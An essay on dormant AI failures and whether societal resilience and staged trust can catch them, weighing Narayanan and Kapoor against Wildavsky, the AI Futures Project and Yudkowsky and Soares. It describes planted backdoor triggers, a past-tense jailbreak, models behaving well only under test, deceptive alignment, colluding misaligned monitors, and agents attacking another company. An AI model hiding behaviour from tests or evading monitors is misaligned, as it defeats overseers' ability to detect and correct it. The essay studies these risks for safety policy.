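# Dormant AI failures and the case for resilience

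## Resilience and dormant failures: what the dispute is about

AI resilience is an approach to the risks of artificial intelligence that relies on society's ability to notice harm early, limit the damage and repair the cause. Its advocates doubt that anyone can foresee most of the ways an AI system will go wrong, so they put much of their effort into dealing with failures when they happen. Critics say this approach is poorly suited to dormant failures, which are harmful behaviours that a system already has but shows only under a condition that testing did not cover. Such a system could pass every test, work well for millions of people for a year, and then do something harmful the first time a particular situation comes up. The dispute is about whether noticing and repairing harms still works against failures of this kind.

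### Resilience and nonproliferation

The debate rests on a definition from legal scholarship. In *Resilience*, a law review article on governing new technologies, Marchant and Stevens (2017) define resilience in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They give the example of a power company in a storm, where the two parts of resilience are how few homes lose electricity and how soon the company reconnects those that do. They compare resilience with three older tools. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance and reduces them to a tolerable level, precaution holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, and liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Resilience takes effect after something has gone wrong, but people have to prepare it beforehand.

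Artificial intelligence was their example of a technology best suited to resilience. They judged the danger of a superintelligent machine "diffuse and distant", and thought monitoring and kill switches were a sensible answer to whatever real harms emerged. They allowed an exception for technologies whose likely risks are serious and irreversible, where they thought the case for restriction in advance was much stronger. Much of the present dispute is about whether dormant failures belong under that exception.

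Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, adopted the definition in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that early harms will be visible and that people will repair them. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might require licences, control exports of hardware, or ban developers from publishing a model for anyone to download. Nonproliferation would leave regulators with fewer developers to watch, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that a flaw in one model would then reach the many products that depend on it.

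Later documents define resilience more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives nearly the same list. Under this definition, "resisting" includes outside audits before release, which are a form of testing. Since a dormant failure is one that testing missed, the narrower sense matters more: the capacity a society or system builds, before harm occurs, to limit, absorb and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI harms.

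Small incidents are supposed to help build this capacity. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) lists AI agents that wiped companies' code or leaked sensitive information. He suggests that one could see the less damaging incidents as a good sign, because they show that adopters are learning, but adds that the amount of damage involved in learning matters. Adopters can't learn early from a dormant failure unless the condition that triggers it happens to occur while the stakes are low.

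### What testing covers before release

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on billions or trillions of examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. When its predictions are wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specification. Then they build the model into a product, with a chat window, filters and perhaps access to the web, and release it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell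 access, while others publish them for anyone to download and run.

A model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, so a developer cannot find a fault by reading through the program. Researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, so most of the evidence about a model comes from prompting it and looking at the answers. A test set of a million prompts covers almost none of the possible ones. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or a trillion, sequences of three words, and 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty. Most of these are nonsense, but, as *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) points out, nothing restricts users to proper grammar, and most texts run well past three words.

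Testing is less hopeless than the raw count suggests, because models tend to handle similar prompts in similar ways. A tester who asks about the capital of Peru also learns something about how the model handles the capital of Chile. Tests miss behaviour that depends on a feature no test prompt had. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) mentions typos, dialect, emotional language and unstated assumptions among the things real users bring to their prompts, and calls full coverage impractical. Such a feature can be small. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training.

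Finding the right prompt may not be enough either, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked at prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, that had produced no failure in five attempts. Some of them failed when tried more times. The researchers then ranked the prompts by their content and their relation to other prompts. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the observed hidden failures in Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and 18.7% of those in Google's Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Testing only the top tenth would still miss roughly three quarters or more of the hidden failures. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

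Developers can test a new model in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes identifying details from these conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the results. This covers ordinary use without anyone having to imagine each failure in advance. Developers can also estimate the rate of misbehaviour before release and later compare it with what users encounter. However, the replays can only start from what people have already typed.

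### One failure, from training to repair

Suppose a company trains an assistant to write computer code. Its training data include a few dozen scripts for an old database format that hardly anyone still uses. Most of the scripts come from one forum thread and mistakenly delete the original file before checking that the copy is complete. The model learns to do the same and now has a dormant failure. The trigger, meaning the input or situation that brings the failure out, is a request involving that file type.

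The company tests the assistant on 5,000 coding tasks, and it passes. If one request in 200,000 involves the old format, a test set that mirrors ordinary use has about a 97.5% chance of containing no such request. After release the assistant handles 400,000 requests a day, so the format turns up about twice a day. An activation is any occasion when the trigger occurs and the failure follows. The first user to lose a file blames herself and restores it from last night's backup, while the next, who has no backup, suspects his disk. On the ninth day an archivist reads the script before running it, notices that the commands are in the wrong order, and reports this to the company.

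That is recognition, when someone notices an activation and identifies it as a failure of the system. By then there have been about sixteen activations, among users who had no reason to connect their bad luck with anyone else's. Now the company can reproduce the fault, add the format to its tests and retrain the model on corrected examples. Because it runs the model on its own servers, every customer gets the new version. If it had published the weights, it could have offered a corrected model, but the old copies still in use would keep the fault. The first user's backup was a downstream defence, meaning a protection outside the model, and it limited the harm before anyone knew there was a fault.

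Nobody in this story meant any harm. If someone had posted the bad scripts on purpose so that the assistant would learn from them, the same failure would be a backdoor, meaning a dormant failure that someone planted and tied to a trigger they chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small example. The researchers train a model to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger" before the question and train the model to agree with the user instead. When the backdoor works, the model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appears, while its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 0.88. A tester would have to guess the phrase, because nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals it.

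A trigger can be a situation rather than a code word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted several behaviours with such triggers in a small Qwen model. One is an inappropriate romantic turn when a user shows acute emotional vulnerability. Another affects the political views the model expresses, but only when the user both asks about policy and claims a federal role. The researchers also trained the model to give ordinary helpful answers to prompts close to the trigger, so that the behaviour would stay off there. This weakens the assumption that a model's behaviour on one test prompt indicates its behaviour on similar prompts, at least where someone has deliberately trained the model to defeat it.

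### How the trigger arrives

The old file format is a chance trigger, one that turns up at random in ordinary use. Similarly, "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically when users kept a conversation going for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. At the extreme, ordinary use itself is the trigger. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

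A future-condition trigger is one that cannot occur yet. The simplest example is a later date, and the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024 tied a planted behaviour to the year named in the prompt. Testers can type in a false date, but it is harder to fake a role that the system has never had. An assistant that drafts payments for a clerk to approve may do so faultlessly for years, but that record contains no case in which the assistant made the final decision.

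When a failure has a chosen trigger, an attacker or the system itself decides when it happens. An attacker who planted the phrase "Quartz ledger" can wait until it is worth using. Deceptive alignment requires no attacker. The system appears to follow its developers' intentions during evaluation and early use, then turns harmful once it has acquired enough power. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who expect superintelligence see this as a ticking time bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an engineering problem, though they accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

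The dispute over resilience is mainly about how a dormant failure is triggered, which is a separate question from whether anyone planted it. A date can trigger a planted backdoor, for example, and a promotion can trigger a fault that nobody planted. The more a system is used, the sooner a chance trigger will occur, but use today cannot trigger a failure that depends on a condition that does not yet exist. Someone who controls the trigger can also choose a moment when the damage will be large.

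The two sides disagree about whether planted failures persist through later training and inspection, whether dormant failures also arise when nobody plants them, how fast wide use exposes the rare ones, and how much harm a first activation can do before people recognize the failure and start repairing it.

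## The case for resilience: early harms can be seen and repaired

The fullest argument that society can deal with AI failures as they arise is Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They present it as a worldview and describe what they see as the median outcome, so they do not claim that nothing worse could happen. They also leave out military AI. Their reasoning about failures rests on five premises:

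1. AI spreads slowly into highly consequential uses, because safety concerns, regulation and the pace of organisational change hold it back.
2. Before anyone gives a system access to consequential decisions, it has to show "reliable performance in less critical contexts".
3. A system that misbehaves in those contexts faces "immediate shutdown and redesign".
4. The main defences against misuse, and against AI that acts contrary to its developer's or user's intent, lie downstream of the model.
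5. Advances in AI make deception easier, but they also improve the detection of deception.

They conclude that people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, even when it is far more advanced than today, and that governments should therefore invest in resilience and reject nonproliferation.

These premises contain two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is for staged trust, which means giving a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. Dormant failures mainly threaten staged trust, because it protects people only if failures appear during that early work. The second is for downstream defences, such as the backup that saved one user's file in the database example. These limit harm whatever the cause, so they can work against a failure that nobody has seen before.

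### Slow adoption and staged trust

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of an AI method from its adoption. A company can release a new model overnight, but a hospital or a bank needs much longer to reorganise its work around one. In earlier work with colleagues, they listed about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or neglect a child. Most of these applications used decades-old statistical techniques with a small number of hand-picked variables.

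Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is a major reason for this delay, because testers find it harder to anticipate every condition of use when a model is more complex. Critics of resilience start from the same weakness of testing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it slows adoption where a hidden fault would do the most damage, because it makes organisations and regulators cautious about those uses. They also expect regulators to catch up when a new danger appears. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading.

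Their best example of slow progress is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed a few hours to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because each round of road trials could only be a little larger than the last. Over such a period, a fault that occurs once in a thousand miles has many chances to appear.

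The evidence for slow adoption outside safety-critical work is less direct. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The survey is now two years old, and office use is weak evidence of how soon a hospital will let a model prescribe drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. They accepted that regulators might step in too late if this changed, and called the adoption rate a key metric to track.

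Slow adoption gives people time to notice faults, and they are supposed to use that time to extend trust in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this in their reply to the paperclip maximizer, a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down. They argue that a paperclip maximizer would never get near the world's resources, because its lack of common sense would already have shown in smaller jobs. They see this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not a result of luck or unusual foresight.

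Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market rewards companies that take this path. Waymo, which introduced its self-driving cars cautiously, has the best safety results of the four companies they compare and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a poor safety culture, had to sell the unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are too few to show that safety helped cause these outcomes, since they also differed in money, technology and timing. But Cruise's loss of its licence is a fairly clear case of a safety failure hurting a business.

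When a self-driving car hits someone, people know within minutes that something has gone wrong and whose car it was. Harms from social media are harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that things went worse there. People have blamed recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, for many social ills, but researchers still disagree about what the algorithms caused. Companies arguably gave safety too little attention, and regulators were slow to act. Transport has also had a century longer than social media to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

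Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to collect evidence early and require transparency, so that people can trace harms to their causes. These measures matter for dormant failures because staged trust works only if a failure activates early, while the stakes are low, and someone recognises it. The company behind the faulty coding assistant, for example, could not redesign anything until the archivist reported the fault.

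The paperclip robot's fault is easy to find because it affects how the robot handles every loosely worded command, so a month of errands would reveal it. If a robot behaved sensibly on every errand and went wrong only when it had access to a warehouse, the same month would make its owner more confident without making the robot any safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip maximizer works against systems that are generally over-literal or careless, but much less well against a system whose fault has a narrow trigger. They address part of that problem separately, under the heading of deception.

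### Downstream defence

The argument for downstream defence starts from misuse, the use of a working AI system to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who tries to trick a company's employee into giving away a password. The attacker asks a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Each request is innocent by itself, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that nobody can reliably build safety against misuse into the model. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the employee better, and they work equally well if a human wrote the message.

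Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to a system that causes harm when nobody intends it to. Better cybersecurity and well-protected infrastructure would also limit a misbehaving AI system. They add controls from other branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can make its actions reversible, so that people have time to undo mistakes. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and monitoring software can refer unusual behavior to a person for a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without properly checking them, or the supervised system to lose out to a faster and less safe competitor.

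Suppose a firm lets an assistant pay its suppliers. The account it uses never holds more than $20,000, and the bank delays any payment to a new recipient by a day. A clerk reviews the delayed payments each morning. After two years of faultless work, an unusual invoice triggers a dormant failure, and the assistant tries to send all the money to a stranger. The firm can lose at most $20,000, and the clerk has a day to stop the payment. These safeguards don't require anyone to know that the failure exists or understand its cause, and they don't rely on the assistant's good record.

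These protections have to cover the route the harm takes. If the same assistant can also change suppliers' bank details in the firm's records, the account limit does not protect payments that staff later make from another account. Someone also has to pay for and maintain the protections. This is easiest when a task has a natural limit, such as the balance of an account, and harder when a system has broad access and can act in many ways.

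Staged trust can also weaken downstream defence. It gives more freedom to systems that have behaved well, so after two good years the firm may raise the limit on the account or drop the one-day delay. If the clean record was misleading, the firm has removed the protection that would have limited its first loss. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. But a system with a dormant failure makes few errors until its trigger occurs, so this pressure is weak before the failure, when controls could still limit the loss.

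Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the consequences could be severe where one company has enormous reach. If a single agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophic loss of data, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for it. They consider the concentration of power the larger problem because it creates single points of failure, and they propose decentralisation.

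### Deception and speculative risk

A deceptively aligned system would deliberately defeat staged trust by behaving well until it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem and want developers to work on it both during development and after release. They note that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluations of powerful models. They compare the problem with cybersecurity, where defenders have advantages over attackers. Defenders can examine the inside of the suspect system, use other AI systems to help search it, and place several layers of protection behind the model.

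For dormant failures, the most important of these advantages is that defenders can inspect the model's internals. A method that found the failure in the model's weights would not need the trigger to occur, so it could catch failures that staged trust misses. Narayanan and Kapoor say that how much defenders gain depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent. They also argue that AI improves both deception and its detection, but they do not measure which is improving faster. People who expect superintelligence think a sufficiently capable system would easily defeat any such check. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good detection will be when it matters, and describing the problem as one of engineering does not resolve it.

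Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research might establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance, unless someone intervened, was either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected only how little astronomers knew, and further measurements settled the question. A forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance in the next decade is different, because measurements can't remove the uncertainty about what people will do.

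A speculative risk in this sense can still deserve attention, and they recommend more research on it, but they reject using made-up probabilities to justify restrictions that many people could reasonably refuse. The asteroid comparison is weaker for dormant failures. Astronomers could settle the question by continuing to watch YR4, but watching a model behave well in ordinary use does not show whether it would behave well under a trigger that has not occurred. Settling that would require inspecting the model's internals or running tests that happen to contain the trigger.

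Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups. Three of these, which include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help under any view of AI. The fourth includes competition between developers and the open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan sums up society's preparation for catastrophic risks with the words "We have work to do but we're on track."

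### Attackers do not wait for slow adoption

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. He argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities emerge without even its developers knowing. He thought this could justify governments stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

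In their reply, they separate two claims that readers of the first essay had often merged. The slow spread of technology explains why AI will not quickly replace large numbers of workers, but it does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". On misuse, their case depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in protection.

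Computer security is their main evidence that defenders can do well. For years, programmers have used fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers find weaknesses on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, fuzzing became a routine part of defence. Similarly, people dealt with the early internet worms by improving software updates and paying those who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

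Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time during these transitions, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at particular risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these institutions as well as for technology companies. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, since an attacker needs much more than information.

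Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation partly because they think it buys little time. Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons was expensive, but it was possible because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, for instance by giving defenders time to prepare. But if restriction is the main defence, one technical breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and society would face the consequences unprepared. Narayanan similarly writes in his slides that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden" when they come.

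This reasoning fits some dormant failures better than others. Slow adoption limits what a criminal who has planted a backdoor can do at first, because he has to wait until his victims adopt the model, while a criminal who uses an AI system to write malicious software can start on the day he gets access to it. Once the victims have adopted the backdoored model, the usual advantage of defenders is less certain, because the company that runs the model can examine its weights but only the attacker knows the trigger.

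The argument also depends on money and competence. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming. They give that as one reason why restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive. The second essay therefore argues for investment in resilience more than it predicts it. It warns that governments that do not invest in defences will have to take more burdensome and less effective actions.

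### Wildavsky and learning from error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed the argument behind this approach in the 1970s and 1980s. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter objecting to the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error. He argued that people become safer by learning from mistakes. First models are rarely reliable, and their builders remove the faults as they gain experience. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived a rule of no trials without guarantees. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors stay uncorrected.

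Wildavsky expanded this into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, as when a regulator bans a drug until its maker proves it safe. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book. Wildavsky thought that modern societies spent too much on anticipation, because most predicted dangers never arrive and the money spent on preventing them can't be used to deal with those that do.

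Dormant failures are a problem for this view because it relies on coping with dangers "after they have become manifest". *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in *Reason*, describes many people making "small forays into the world", some of whom are harmed, while society lets each danger "show its head" before deciding how to respond. If a danger stays hidden during all the small forays, people have no errors to learn from. More trials help only if the danger's trigger can occur in them.

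In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky described the choice between anticipation and resilience as a matter of balance, and wrote that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response". He wanted society to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occurred. He also thought a country should use several sources of energy, so that it could still respond if something went wrong with one, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. Applied to AI, this would favour several independently built systems, since they are less likely to share a dormant failure.

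He and Sanford Weiner had stated a stricter condition the year before in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978). When a situation is so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, they wrote, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

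Dalcher (2011), a specialist in project management, also recommends learning from small errors and argues that, to make this safe, the actions people try should be small, recognisable and reversible. The coding assistant's first activations were small, and the user with a backup could reverse the damage, but nobody recognised the activations for nine days. A backdoor's first activation may be neither small nor reversible. Under Wildavsky's own conditions, anticipation would then be the better strategy, provided that people had some reason to expect a failure of that size.

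### The Morris worm and useful accidents

The newest version of this argument treats some accidents as valuable. In August 2026, a commentator who studies the history of hacking wrote *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* for the Foundation for American Innovation. The piece responded to an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are practically inevitable in complex technological systems, however well people manage them. Perrow thought that society might therefore redesign or abandon some technologies. The commentator replies that society may decide that an accident costs less than rebuilding, and that accidents teach people how to prevent worse ones.

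His main example is the Morris worm. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to measure the size of the network, but a bug made it overwhelm the machines it reached. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Three hours after the release, a scientist at Berkeley posted a warning that the network was under attack. Teams at Berkeley and MIT analysed the program overnight and organised a defence, mostly by contacting people they happened to know.

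The worm caused disruption, but it also exposed weaknesses before someone with worse intentions used them. It was a domestic accident with an identifiable author, and specialists could work out what it did. The Foundation for American Innovation commentator calls accidents like this legible and says that "we should treat them as a gift". Officials and researchers met five days after the worm and agreed that someone had to be in charge of such emergencies. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which became a starting point for later teams around the world.

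The Morris worm is a less encouraging comparison for dormant failures. It acted as soon as Morris released it, and people noticed it because a bug made it slow their computers down. Morris had designed the program to erase its tracks and look like an ordinary process, so without the bug it might have spread for much longer before anyone looked for it. People could learn from it without suffering great harm because it carried nothing intended to cause damage. They can learn from a dormant failure in a similar way if its first activation is small and somebody recognises it, but an attacker who controls the trigger has no reason to start with a small one. The commentator similarly concedes that malicious opponents will not disclose their methods as OpenAI did.

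Learning from the worm also took a long time. CERT's official announcement came five weeks after the attack, and its first staff were four part-time workers, some with no background in security. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, many countries still had no comparable team. Groups in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region built their own networks through years of meetings, joint exercises and personal acquaintance, and the commentator says they finished around 2005. He thinks the difficult part was getting strangers to trust one another with information about attacks, and he doubts there will be anything close to seventeen years to build that trust for AI.

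## The objection: a clean record may say nothing about a hidden trigger

Specialists could learn from the Morris worm because it misbehaved on its first evening. Staged trust relies on faulty AI systems doing much the same, and going wrong while their work is still unimportant. The objection concerns systems that don't. It has four steps:

1. Under staged trust, an organisation gives a system more consequential work because it has done less critical work well.
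2. Until its trigger occurs, a system with a dormant failure does that work as well as a sound system does.
3. A future-condition trigger cannot occur during the less critical work, and whoever controls a chosen trigger can keep it from occurring then.
4. When the trigger could not have occurred, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the system has the failure, so the record is no evidence either way.

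An organisation that promotes systems based on their records would therefore be as likely to promote the faulty one as the sound one. The argument does not require a clever system or a malicious person.

### What a clean record can rule out

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a clean record is worth. Take the firm whose assistant pays its suppliers, and suppose that at the start the firm sees a 1% chance that the assistant has a dormant failure. The figure is only for illustration. Let *q* be the probability that, if the failure exists, it would have activated during the record and someone would have recognised it. A faulty assistant then produces a clean record with probability 1 − *q*. To keep the sum simple, assume that a sound assistant always produces one. After a clean record, the probability that the assistant is faulty is:

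0.01 × (1 − *q*) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.99]

If the trigger could not have occurred, *q* is 0 and the firm's estimate stays at 1%, whether the record covers two months or twenty years. If the failure would have come to light with probability 0.99, the estimate falls to about 0.01%. Recognition matters as much as the trigger does. If the trigger was almost certain to occur but people would have recognised only half of such failures, *q* is about 0.5 and the clean record just halves the estimate.

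The firm doesn't know what kind of trigger it faces. Suppose it thinks that four out of five possible failures have triggers that two years of work would have exposed with probability 0.99, and that the fifth has a trigger that could not have occurred in that work. Two clean years then lower the probability of a failure from 1% to about 0.21%. The firm is right to be more confident, but about 96% of the remaining risk comes from the kind of failure that its record could not have exposed, so another two clean years of the same work would lower the risk very little.

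Now suppose the firm responds by raising the limit on the assistant's account from $20,000 to $2 million. If a failure would empty the account, the expected loss was 1% of $20,000, or $200, at the start. With the higher limit, it is 0.21% of $2 million, or about $4,200. The firm has good reason to think the assistant is safer than before, but its expected loss is now about twenty times larger.

The objection comes in two versions. The modest version concerns rare, unintended failures, such as a fault triggered by one odd invoice. Here *q* is low only because the conditions for the failure have not come up. The strong version concerns a capable system that keeps *q* low by behaving well until it can succeed at something its developers would have stopped. Most people who raise the objection against Narayanan and Kapoor have the strong version in mind, which requires considerably more assumptions.

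### The AI Futures Project on control without alignment

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a later Asterisk article written jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, the group's members say they expect AI to radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI systems automate AI research.

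They first object that companies do not grant trust in stages, as the essay says they do. They quote its claim that a system would have to prove itself in less critical contexts, and offer Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as a counterexample. The company had instructed Grok to "avoid political correctness". After an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

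The Grok case is good evidence that a large company will skip the early stages, but it is little help in judging dormant failures, because the fault appeared within hours and the company took the system offline. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly that response to a system that misbehaves so openly, though they would hardly expect the system to return so quickly.

The AI Futures Project has a better point about who adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor look at hospitals and courts, which buy software slowly, but the people who work there can start using a chatbot right away. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This use has mostly bypassed institutions, so there may be no point at which anyone examines a system's record and decides whether to trust it.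 But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, which limits the harm one bad answer can do.

Their second complaint is about control without alignment. Alignment means giving a system goals that match what people want. Control means limiting and watching the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, so that it does little harm whatever its goals. The group accepts that control is an important part of a safety plan, especially while AI is close to human ability. It gives people more time, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The group even grants that control might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

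To explain why it would stop working, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Ordinary computer security relies on assuming that some parts of your system, such as the spam filter, are not working against you, that no attacker will spend a government's budget on you in particular, and that the law will still be there after an attack. None of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

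Intelligence agencies do face opponents of that sort, and they don't rely on computer security alone. The CIA has to ask whether any of its own staff are Russian spies. A spy is a close human equivalent of a dormant failure with a chosen trigger. He deliberately keeps his employment record clean, so his employers can't use it to clear him.

The group adds that protection may fail if the defenders also rely on AI. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each use a misaligned system to guard against the other's, and the two systems make a deal. The group concedes that defence might be possible if only some of the systems were misaligned. Protection could also fail in a milder way without any scheming. If a firm monitors its payments assistant with a second copy of the same model, both copies may miss the same odd invoice.

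This argument applies to downstream defences only when the opponent is capable and hostile. It does not weaken the account limit or the one-day delay against an assistant that mishandles an unusual invoice, because that assistant isn't trying to get around them. The Mossad comparison covers only what would follow if people faced such an opponent. The group argues separately, from its forecasts of how fast AI will improve, that they will.

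### Yudkowsky and Soares on having one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strong version of this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that failure on "the first really dangerous try" is fatal. The book divides the future into two periods, Before and After. Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it could, so it must never try. Researchers can only run survivable experiments Before, but what they learn has to hold After.

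*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, illustrates the difficulty with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you test him as mock dictator of your town. The townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and deny him the job, so you learn little from his conduct about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky has since made the same point about money in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). You can't find out whether someone is safe with a billion dollars by lending him ten, because he could repay the ten and steal the billion without having changed at all, simply by recognizing which sum is worth stealing.

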